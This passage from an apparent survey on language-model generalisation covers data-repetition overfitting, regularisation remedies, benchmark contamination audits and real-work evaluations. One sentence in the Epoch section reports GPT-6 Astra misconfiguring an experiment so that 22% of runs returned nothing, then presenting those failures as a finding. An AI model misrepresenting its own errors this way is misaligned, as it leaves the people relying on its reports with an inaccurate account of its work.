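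When a model makes a single pass through its training text, a shortage of text raises its loss on training text and held-out text alike, so it does not create a generalisation gap. Limited text added 0.05 nats to both of Gopher's losses. A model can therefore have almost no gap and still be much worse than it would be with more text.

### A guarantee for large language models

A small measured gap does not guarantee that a model will generalise. The compression bounds described earlier can provide a guarantee, but they need independent examples, and the tokens in a document depend on one another. In *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds for Large Language Models*, Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2024) treated whole documents as the examples and obtained the first bounds for language models that were better than random guessing. Because there are far fewer documents than tokens, they had to compress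 the models so much that performance suffered badly.

Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better with Scale*, work with single tokens instead. They compare the loss on each token with the average loss the model would have if that token were redrawn after the same preceding text. These differences average zero given the preceding text, so the proof doesn't need to assume that tokens are independent.

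In their worked case, a model has read 20 tokens per parameter, and rounding reduces each parameter to 3 bits. The compressed file then holds $3/20$ of a bit per training token, or about a tenth of a nat, which they round to $1/9$. The gap is at most the sum of four parts:

| Part of the bound | Nats per token |
|---|---|
| File size per token (1/9) times the blind-guess loss (11) | 1.22 |
| Mixing in a little blind guessing, to cap the worst possible loss | 0.47 |
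| Damage from rounding the parameters | 0.10 |
| Variation in the loss from token to token | 0.03 |
| Total | about 1.8 |

The model's loss on its training text is around 2 nats, so the guarantee is about 3.8, far below the loss of 11 from blind guessing. The earlier compression bound takes a square root, which would have made the first part about 2.6. Finzi and colleagues avoid this by measuring how much the loss varies. When it varies little, the averages converge faster, for much the same reason that bounds are tighter for rules with no training errors.

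The generalisation bound tightens as models grow, as long as the number of tokens per parameter stays at 20. Finzi and colleagues measured this on the Pythia models, an open family with 70 million to 12 billion parameters. In larger models the loss varied less, and rounding the parameters increased it less. However, the terms for these two effects are the smallest parts of the bound, and the other parts stay the same at a fixed number of bits per parameter.

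A second argument concerns how much a model learns from its training text. Suppose a sender and a receiver start with identical untrained networks. The sender encodes each token using the network's current predictions, with a code length equal to the loss, and both networks then train on that token. At the end the receiver has both the text and the trained model. The total code length, minus the code length of the same text under the finished model's predictions, is an estimate of the information in the model.

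For the Pythia models, this estimate grew roughly with the square root of the number of parameters. A model 100 times larger is trained on 100 times as many tokens but holds only about ten times the information, so the information per token falls to about a tenth. Counting bits per parameter gives a tighter bound for models of Pythia's size, and the second argument would give the tighter one only from 20 to 30 billion parameters. The second argument also assumes that training losses keep following the scaling law, without explaining why they do.

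The guarantee applies to a rounded and slightly smoothed copy of the model, and only to new draws of the next token in contexts from its training text. If that text contains half a recipe for lentil soup, the guarantee covers other words that could have come next, but not a new recipe or a user's question about what to cook for someone with a nut allergy.

### Overfitting returns when text runs short

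Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-training under infinite compute*, cite estimates that each year web text grows by 3% while the computation spent on training language models grows fourfold. Developers can use the extra computation by training on the same text again. But on a second pass the weights already depend on the text, so the recorded loss no longer estimates the population risk. For example, a phone number on a web page is nearly unpredictable the first time, but the model may have memorised it by the second, which lowers the training loss without helping it predict any other page.

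Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, found that a few repetitions do little harm. A model with 8.7 billion parameters that read 44 billion tokens four times ended with a loss only 0.5% higher than one that read 178 billion different tokens once. They proposed replacing $D$ in the scaling law with an effective amount of data. For $U$ unique tokens and $r$ extra epochs, it is

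$$D'=U+U\,r^*\big(1-e^{-r/r^*}\big),\qquad r^*\approx15$$

Four epochs are then worth 3.7 epochs of fresh text, and 16 are worth 10.5. No number of epochs is worth more than 16.

Under this formula, repeating data can stop lowering the loss but can never raise it. Muennighoff and colleagues had seen the loss rise in some runs, such as one with 44 epochs, but expected that suitable regularisation would prevent this. Kim and colleagues studied the rise directly, using 200 million tokens of web text. The held-out loss of a 300-million-parameter model rose when it was trained for too many epochs. Larger models did not solve the problem, since one with 1.4 billion parameters did worse than one with 600 million even when each was trained for its own best number of epochs.

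Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, describe the harm with a separate penalty. In its simplest form,

$$L=E+\frac{A}{N^\alpha}+\frac{B}{\big(U(1+r)\big)^\beta}+P\,r\,\frac NU$$

The third term treats repeated tokens as new, and the last adds a penalty for overfitting. The penalty doubles if the model size or the number of extra epochs doubles, or if the amount of unique text halves. They used a more flexible version and earlier laws to choose models for 500 million unique tokens and the same amount of computation, then trained each model. The one chosen using Muennighoff's law had 950 million parameters and reached a loss of 2.96 nats after 7 epochs. The one chosen using the more flexible version had 2.2 billion parameters and reached 2.88 nats after 3 epochs.

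Studies had seemed to give contradictory advice on how many epochs to use. In *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, Chai and Xiong (2026) trace much of the disagreement to what each study held fixed. They found that the extra loss from repeating text, compared with using fresh text, is about $0.02\,z^{1.07}$ bits per byte. It depends almost entirely on $z=rN/U$, where $r$ is the number of repeats after the first epoch, $N$ is the number of parameters and $U$ is the number of unique tokens. For a model with 300 million parameters trained for four epochs, the extra loss is 0.031 with 600 million unique tokens and 0.003 with 6 billion. When they kept the text fixed and enlarged the model from 127 million to 2 billion parameters, the best number of epochs fell from about 15 to 4. The best number barely changed when the text grew along with the model.

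Extra epochs raised the loss in about a quarter of the repeated runs that Chai and Xiong could compare with a single pass over the same text. Repeating one portion of the text several times in a row before moving to the next was much worse than spreading the repeats out.

### Models with many experts

Many recent language models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains several expert sub-networks, and a router sends each token to only a few of them, so the model can have many parameters without using them all on every token. Jha, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, found that these models overfit more than ordinary, "dense" ones. With 80 million active parameters, dense models could train on the same text 8 times without much harm, but mixtures began to get worse at 4 repetitions. The mixtures did better than dense models on fresh text but worse by 32 repetitions.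 The damage depended mainly on the total number of parameters, including the inactive ones.

Part of the reason may be that the router settles early on which expert handles each token. In one mixture, after a tenth of the training, 60% of tokens kept the same main expert from one check to the next, and over 95% did so by the end. Each expert therefore trains repeatedly on the same small share of the text. However, dropout greatly reduced overfitting without making the router less settled, so Jha and colleagues suspect that what each expert learns matters more than the routing.

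### Remedies and their measured gains

Weight decay, which shrinks every weight a little at each step, works much like the ridge penalty. Kim and colleagues found that their largest models needed about 30 times the usual amount, and with it the held-out loss kept falling as models grew. Lovelace and colleagues raised weight decay from 0.1 to 1.0 and cut the overfitting coefficient $P$ by about 70%. By their simplest formula, a model can then train for about three times as many extra epochs with the same overfitting penalty. Jha and colleagues saw no measurable effect, but they tested no values above 0.4.

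Averaging several models helped further. For models with 300 million parameters, Kim and colleagues estimate that the loss of a very large ensemble would approach 3.27, compared with 3.43 for a single model of unlimited size. The best ensembles used members trained with less weight decay and for more epochs than is best for a single model. This is expected from the bias-variance decomposition, because averaging already removes part of the variance. They estimate that with more and larger members, the method needs 5.17 times less text than the standard one. That figure is an extrapolation to infinitely many infinitely large models, but a single small model trained to imitate an ensemble of eight kept 83% of the ensemble's improvement.

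In June 2026, two groups reported on hiding or altering part of the input during training, so that the model is rarely trained on exactly the same problem twice. In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 150-million-parameter model on 75 million tokens.

| Change to the training text | Lowest held-out loss | Epoch |
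|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
| Hide 15% of tokens | 3.910 | 28 |
| Replace 15% of tokens with random ones | 3.841 | 28 |
| Replace 5%, read half the sequences backwards, sometimes predict further ahead | 3.805 | 68 |

In *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) supplemented the usual loss with a second one, computed on a copy of the text with some tokens hidden. For a model with 1.4 billion parameters and 100 million unique tokens, this lowered the held-out loss from 3.347 to 3.317. They estimate that the method helps about as much as having 1.3 times as much unique text. Their gain from hiding tokens is much smaller than Chen's, at least partly because their baseline already had strong weight decay and Chen's had very little. Their result is the better guide to how much hiding tokens would help a developer who has already tuned weight decay.

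Developers can also change how they present the text to the model. *Scaling Repeated-Data Pretraining* (2026) used smaller batches and regrouped the documents into new sequences at each epoch, among other changes. Together, these moved the best stopping point for a model with 1.5 billion parameters from epoch 20 to epoch 32.

None of the methods that Jha and colleagues tried fully made up for the lack of fresh text. But a model's held-out loss can rise without the model getting worse at its tasks. *Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions could keep improving after held-out loss began to rise. Suppose the probability a model gives to the right answer falls from 10% to 8%, while that of the best wrong answer falls from 5% to 2%. The loss on the right answer rises, but that answer goes from twice as likely as the best wrong one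 to four times as likely. Whether the model has overfitted therefore depends on which loss matters to the user.

### Does breadth remove sampling bias?

If the training text covers nearly everything people write about, few uses will be entirely new. Many groups that would be missing from a narrower collection, like group C in the importance-weighting example, are present but rare in a broad one. A large model, like the parabola in that example, can be accurate on rare groups without losing accuracy on common ones. On this view, a collection needs to include each kind of text, but the proportions don't have to be right.

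GPT-3 gave this argument practical support. It could translate or answer questions when given a few examples in its prompt, although its developers had trained it only to predict text. Models with lower loss on web text have usually done better on other tasks too, as Chinchilla did compared with Gopher.

But a model also needs enough examples of a rare group, and most languages have several orders of magnitude less text available than English. Muennighoff and colleagues note that filtering one web collection leaves on the order of 100 million tokens for Basque, Punjabi or Slovenian. Kim and colleagues used twice that amount to study a future shortage of text, so these languages already face such a shortage. Lovelace and colleagues make the same point about specialised subjects such as mathematics and code.

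Other kinds of text can make up for some of this. Jha and colleagues repeated academic papers up to 32 times in a mixture that also contained fresh web text. The larger the share of web text, the less the repetition hurt predictions of academic text. Web text gave no such protection when they repeated computer code instead. They suggest this is because academic writing resembles web text more than code does. If so, a broad mixture helps least with the material that differs most from the rest.

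Some evidence from 2026 suggests that language models still handle unusual text poorly, even within a web collection. Xu and colleagues examined the 0.1% of held-out tokens where their masking method improved most over ordinary training. About 16% of these were in non-English or transliterated text, and others followed rare names or a mixture of scripts. The token itself was often a common word or a comma, but the unfamiliar words before it made it hard to predict. This evidence is indirect because it compares two training methods and gives no error rate for any language.

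Developers also discard most of what they collect. One widely used filter keeps 2.4% of a pool of 280 trillion tokens. Because it selects for quality rather than at random, it may change which subjects and writing styles the model learns from, and Meng's identity shows that having trillions of tokens left does not cancel such a bias. Strict filtering can also raise loss. In experiments by Jha and colleagues, a single pass over unfiltered text gave lower loss than 32 passes over strictly filtered text, and they think a milder filter would probably beat both.

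The web is a sample of what people have published, but users may bring a model requests that they have never published. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* leaves open whether GPT-3 learned new tasks from its prompt or recognised tasks it had met in training. GPT-3 must have learned to translate from its training text, while using an invented word in a sentence looks more like a new task. To the extent that a model only recognises tasks, broad training text helps it only with tasks that appear in that text.

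Held-out text from the same source cannot show where that limit lies. For example, *Scaling an Autoregressive Transformer for Single-Cell Generation* (2026) describes models trained in the same way as language models, but on data from individual cells. Their loss on held-out cells from the training collection fell steadily throughout training. On cells from a different dataset, the loss fell sharply at first, then rose for the rest of the run and ended higher than it began. This happened at every model and dataset size tested, so a team tracking only the loss on cells from the training collection would have kept training while the shift gap widened.

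## 2023 to 2026: contaminated tests and evidence from new problems

Contamination is the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data. Unlike adaptive overfitting, it can happen even if nobody looks at a test score. A hospital that holds back some of its X-rays can check that its model never trained on them, but language model developers collect trillions of tokens from the web, and a public benchmark's questions may be anywhere in that text, including in the benchmark's own files, a blog post that explains the answers, or a set of exercises compiled for fine-tuning.

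Suppose a fraction $c$ of the test questions are contaminated. A model answers a share $r$ of these correctly, and a share $p$ of the questions it has not seen. Its measured accuracy is

$$(1-c)\,p+c\,r=p+c\,(r-p)$$

If $c$ is 30%, $r$ is 95% and $p$ is 60%, the model scores 70.5%, which is 10.5 points too high. A longer test does not reduce this excess. Outsiders usually cannot calculate it, because few developers publish their training text. Even a developer who searches that text for exact copies will miss translations and paraphrases.

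Reddy M and Karmakar (2026), in *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?*, searched the web for 513 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. They found 13.8% of them online together with the correct answer. Models could easily have seen those questions, though the search doesn't show whether any particular model did. They also tested six models on 100 questions, and accuracy fell by an average of 7 percentage points when the questions described their subjects indirectly. That result is weak, partly because one of the models, DeepSeek-R1, got only 29% of the original questions right. This is close to guessing among four options and suggests a scoring fault. The indirect questions may also be harder.

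Another approach is to write a new test that resembles the old one, as Recht and colleagues did for ImageNet. An early example for language models is GSM1k, which Hugh Zhang and colleagues published in 2024 and modelled on GSM8K, a popular set of school arithmetic problems. Some models were less accurate on the new problems, though the strongest lost little accuracy.

### Adding the test to the training text on purpose

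Researchers who control the training text know exactly how contaminated it is. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained models with 34 million to 344 million parameters on web text plus between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions. The models had to write out a solution rather than pick an option.

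Models trained on ten or fewer copies of the test scored about as badly as models trained on none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped to near the maximum. A hundred copies make up about 2% of the largest model's training text and 20% of the smallest's.

Schaeffer and colleagues then changed the problems, either rewording them with the same numbers or keeping the wording and changing the numbers. No model they tested, including those trained on 316 copies of the originals, solved more than 0.04% of the changed problems, or two in 5,000. The models had stored the solutions without learning mathematics they could use on other problems.

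A model is also less likely to reproduce a memorised solution when its output is more random. A language model usually picks each token at random according to its predicted probabilities, and a setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature 0, the model always picks the most likely token. If a model gives each token of a memorised solution a probability of 99% at temperature 1, it reproduces a 100-token solution 37% of the time and a 400-token solution only 2% of the time. In the experiment, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 cut the scores of heavily contaminated models by a factor of up to 40, compared with about 2 for models trained on few copies or none.

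Loss was a more sensitive sign of contamination than the score. Schaeffer and colleagues estimated from the clean models that no amount of computation on uncontaminated text would bring the loss on MATH below 3.59 nats per token. Including a single copy of the test in the training text took almost every model below that, but didn't improve their scores. Training for longer on fresh text weakened the effect. Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems lowered the test loss of models trained on fewer than ten copies of the test, but raised it for models trained on more, apparently because they forgot some of what they had memorised.

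These models are tiny by current standards and could solve practically none of the problems without contamination, so all of their success had to come from memory. A model that can already solve most of MATH would not drop to zero on reworded problems, and the experiment cannot show how much contamination would add to its score.

### Models that recite the test

*Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, a November 2026 audit, looked for contamination in four public base models, which have learned to predict text but have had no further training as assistants. The auditors gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after it had answered. Some then wrote out other questions from the same test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, continued through the programming test HumanEval in order and reproduced the misspelling "examble" from one of the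 original problems.

The audit counts a question as leaked only if the model reproduces the whole question, all its options and the reference answer, ignoring differences in spacing and capitalisation. The table gives leak rates for five of the 20 benchmarks, followed by each model's average score on all 20 and the same average with every leaked question marked wrong.

| | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Hy3-preview | MiMo-V2.5 | ERNIE-5.5-Flash |
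|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 9.1% | 6.7% | 73.8% | 96.3% |
| OpenBookQA (school science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 85.4% |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 0.8% | 5.1% | 4.4% | 80.1% |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 34.6% |
| MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Average score | 77.95 | 79.86 | 80.01 | 85.17 |
| Average, leaked questions marked wrong | 76.48 | 78.55 | 75.03 | 68.55 |

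The correction moves ERNIE from first place to last. So rankings, which Hardt found to be more stable than scores, can still be badly wrong when one developer's training data contain far more of the test than another's.

But the lower score assumes that ERNIE could not have answered any leaked question by itself, so it is not an estimate of what the model can do. On GSM8K the score falls from 91.2 to 17.2. Since 80.1% of the questions leaked, ERNIE must have answered about 86% of the remaining fifth correctly, not far below its 92% on the leaked ones. We cannot tell from the audit whether ERNIE can do most school arithmetic anyway or had also seen questions that it did not recite.

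Benchmarks with a zero in the table may still have leaked. HumanEval+ uses HumanEval's problems with more thorough tests, yet ERNIE's leak rate on it is only 6.1%, because the reproduced code also has to match HumanEval+'s own reference solution. False positives are also possible. All four models appeared to leak 13% to 14% of WinoGrande, but that test uses pairs of sentences that differ in one word, so a model given one sentence can work out the other.

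The audit also repeated two studies of models that had been trained further. In MaxxBench, Gavin Lo and Justin Lo changed the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks from an existing benchmark. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the changed ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell from 83.8% to 68.0%. Training on similar tasks could cause these drops even if the original tasks had not leaked.

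The other study, by Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker, gives more direct evidence that a model had seen test material. They found that Kimi-K3.1-Pro's output sometimes included rules that exist only in a benchmark's hidden tests. When they edited a task to contradict such a rule, the model kept applying the old one. In the audit's replication, hidden rules appeared in its output on 9 of 63 tasks, and in the previous version's output on one. An automatic judge made these counts, and a few of the rules may be conventions that a model could guess. For example, one task asks for a harmony in the style of Bach without mentioning vocal ranges, but standard ranges appear in many textbooks.

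### SWE-bench Verified and its replacement

SWE-bench, released in 2023, tests whether a model can fix real software. Each task comes from a problem that someone reported and a programmer later fixed in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the report and the code from before the fix, and passes if its changes satisfy tests that it cannot see. In 2024 OpenAI had experienced engineers review 1,699 of these tasks, and published 500 that passed the review as SWE-bench Verified. Many AI developers began to report their models' scores on it.

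OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) explains why the company stopped using the benchmark. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI examined 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them.

In 35.5% of the 138, the tests required details that were not in the task description. One test required a function called `get_annotation`, so a correct fix that used any other name failed. In another 18.8%, the tests checked for extra features. In one case, a programmer had fixed three problems at once, and the tests covered all three although the task description included only one. Another 5.1% had other faults.

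These percentages do not apply to the whole benchmark, since OpenAI audited only tasks that a strong model often failed. The 82 flawed tasks are 16.4% of the 500. A model that solved every other task and none of these would score 83.6%, so a score of 80.9% was already close to the highest a model could reach without luck or inside knowledge.

OpenAI also found signs that the models' training data had included information about the tasks. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that the audit considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter named `edit_only`, which the task did not call for, and the model wrote in its reasoning that a later version of the software had introduced it. OpenAI also had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of the problem. Gemini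 did this when given only a task's identification number.

OpenAI concluded that rising scores increasingly reflected exposure to the benchmark during training. The examples prove exposure, but the company did not publish how many tasks each model could recall, so the size of the effect is unknown. If all 31 of GPT-5.2's unlikely successes came from recall, they would account for about 6 points of its score. Private copies of such tasks have the same weakness if the software itself is public. In November 2026 the security company Endor Labs removed 63 of Fable 5.2's solutions from its coding test because the model had recalled the published fixes (*Claude Code with Fable 5.2 scores 36.9% SecPass and 64.8% FuncPass*).

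In February, OpenAI recommended that developers switch to SWE-bench Pro, which has longer and more realistic tasks. The same questioning had produced fewer and milder cases of recall on that benchmark, and no model could reproduce a complete fix from memory. But within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%.

Later that year the company audited this benchmark too. According to OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of them broken, and a separate team of engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

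### Contamination and faulty tests are different problems

Contamination raises scores, while faulty tests can raise or lower them, depending on whether they accept wrong solutions or reject correct ones. In SWE-bench Pro, some tests were too strict, and some tasks left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, all of which lower a capable model's score. Other tests checked so little that an incomplete fix could pass.

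The published figures show that the best model passed many broken tasks. The engineers judged 482 of the 731 tasks sound. A score of 80.3% means passing about 587, so at least 105 of those must have been broken. Weak tests were the main fault in only about 69 tasks. The model therefore passed at least 36 tasks whose main fault should have made them harder, either because it guessed the unstated requirement or because it had already seen it.

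These errors can also cancel out. For example, a model might be able to properly solve 60 of 100 tasks. Twenty of the tasks have tests that are too strict and reject all 12 of the model's correct solutions to them. Ten others have weak tests that accept 4 wrong solutions. The model's score is then $60-12+4=52$. If it has also memorised the answers that 8 of the strict tests accept, its score returns to 60. That score is correct only by coincidence, and the same tests could misjudge another model that has memorised different answers. Removing the contaminated tasks would lower this model's score and repairing the strict tests would raise it, so doing only one may make the estimate worse.

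### Would private tests solve the problem?

If nobody outside can read a test, nobody can train on it, at least not by accident. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, examined 60 language benchmarks and found private ones no more resistant to saturation, the point at which a benchmark can no longer distinguish the best models. They measured it by comparing the gap between the first and fifth best scores, $\Delta$, with its standard error:

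$$\text{saturation}=e^{-(\Delta/\text{SE})^2}$$

A value near 1 means the gap is small enough to be noise. By this measure, 29 of the 60 tests were highly saturated. Larger tests and tests written by experts were less saturated. Older tests tended to be more saturated, though that trend was not statistically significant.

The finding about private tests is much weaker than it sounds, because only four of the 60 benchmarks were private. If two of those four were saturated, the 95% interval for the share of all private benchmarks that are saturated would run from 7% to 93%. Saturation also differs from contamination. Models may all score near the top of a secret test because they have mastered the task.

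The number 29 also depends on how the standard error is calculated. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of questions in the formula with its square root to stop huge tests from dominating. For a test with 10,000 questions and top scores of 90% and 87%, this gives a saturation of 0.64. The usual formula would give practically zero, since a 3-point gap on 10,000 questions is far too large to be chance. When they switched to the usual formula, only 18% of the benchmarks stayed in the same saturation category, although their order changed little.

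Faults in the tests themselves are common. Akhtar and colleagues found documented quality problems, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or contamination, in 40 of the 60 benchmarks. Keeping a test private does not correct errors in its answer key, and it prevents outsiders from finding them.

### Problems that were new to everyone

A model cannot have memorised an answer that did not exist when it was trained. The organisers of the International Mathematical Olympiad keep each year's six problems secret until the contest. In July 2026 two Chinese companies, Huawei and Xiaohongshu, announced that their AI systems had scored 100% on that year's problems, AFP reported in *AI catches up with humans to score 100 at top maths contest*. Seven of the 666 human contestants had perfect scores, according to NDTV.

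These problems were new, but they resembled what the systems had trained on. Decades of earlier olympiad problems and solutions are online, and the contest keeps to the same few areas of mathematics. The result is good evidence of a small generalisation gap on olympiad problems, but it provides little evidence about other kinds of work.

A result from October 2026 is harder to explain by similarity. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether $n$ variables can be set to true or false so that every condition on a list holds, where each condition involves three of the variables. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, the number of steps needed in the worst case grows at least as fast as $2^{cn}$ for some constant $c$ above zero. Computer scientists had relied on this assumption to argue that many other problems are hard. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* refutes the hypothesis with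 an algorithm whose running time has an exponent that grows more slowly than $n$. An internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October without human input. OpenAI released its own refutation, also found by AI, with a computer-checked proof.

No training text could have contained this answer, and much of the literature assumed the opposite, so the model did not produce the algorithm by looking it up. It presumably combined known techniques, as mathematicians also do.

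Even so, solved open problems don't provide an estimate of population risk, because people seldom hear about the problems that AI attempts and fails to solve. Mathematics also has the unusual advantage that a computer can check a proof. If a model finds a valid proof in one attempt out of 1,000, then 5,000 independent attempts and a reliable checker give it a 99.3% chance of success. A user who asks once for something that nobody can check has only a 0.1% chance of getting a correct answer at the same success rate.

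### Easy questions and ordinary work

*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark of 544 questions that are easy for people, such as how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four close variants, and most are private. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but they averaged 85.8% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and all the variants in a group.

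Repetition alone explains part of that drop, because four independent tries that each succeed 97% of the time will all succeed only 89% of the time. The questions are also a biased sample of easy questions, because Kelly and colleagues built each group around one that at least one of five earlier models had got wrong. The error rate on everyday easy questions is therefore probably lower. But people who automate a task need it to work every time, so the rate of consistent success matters more to them than the single-try score.

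Of all the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception, where longer reasoning helped much less than with text. *HumanSightBench* (2026) also found persistent visual errors, with eight models all failing the same 461 of its 2,876 questions in each of three runs. That count predates the addition of GPT-6 Astra. Some of those questions may be faulty, as were many of the SWE-bench tasks that o3 kept failing.

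*Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) put the same questions to 21 models in several different wordings. On GSM8K, the median model answered 93.8% of questions correctly in the original wording, but only 77.8% correctly in every wording. Models also got many questions wrong in the original wording and right in another, and the original wording did not systematically favour them. Much of the inconsistency therefore seems to come from unreliability rather than memorisation of the published text. A drop in scores on reworded questions can easily be mistaken for evidence of contamination.

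Real work differs from both kinds of test because it often has no single correct answer. The research group Epoch AI gave models tasks that its staff do regularly, such as planning research and designing graphics, and graded the results by the standards it applies to employees. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that in the October 2026 round the leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on output length too low for the models it was testing, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as an important finding about the models.

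*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that in November none of six newer or comparable models met the employee standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's index of benchmark results. Models with similar benchmark results can therefore perform very differently at real work.

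One employer's tasks are a small sample, and they change. Epoch had already dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually does it acceptably on the first try. A model can also fail without having overfitted to benchmarks. Hong and colleagues suggest that some developers train for the tests, but also that benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade. In the terms used for hospitals, the second explanation is a shift gap, because the tests sample a different kind of task from the kind employers need.

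### Do models generalise worse than people?

Sutskever told Patel in November 2025 that models generalise far worse than people. This can mean that models need more practice than people, or that they cope worse with new problems after that practice. He is clearly right about practice. Someone who hears 20,000 words a day for 20 years hears about 146 million words, while Chinchilla, a 2022 model, was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, several thousand times as many.

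The best reply is that, however much text the models needed, by late 2026 they could answer new questions that the people who wrote that text could not. On ordinary trick questions, models have almost caught up with people. On SimpleBench, a set of over 200 such questions, nine people averaged 83.7% and Claude Fable scored 81.9%. Its makers have since struck out their statement that people beat every model tested. Kimi-K3.1-Pro's score fell 16 points when its programming tasks were changed, but it still solved 68% of them. Nobody can say whether 16 points is a large drop without scores on the changed tasks from human programmers who had practised the originals.

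The reply does not cover the unevenness that puzzled Sutskever, in which a model does very well on hard tests and then reintroduces a bug it has just fixed. Employers can hire people partly on exam results because someone who passes a hard exam can usually also do the easier parts of the job. That inference is much less safe for models. Some systems in 2026 have solved famous open problems, yet the best models still miscount objects in a picture, so performance has to be tested separately on each kind of task.
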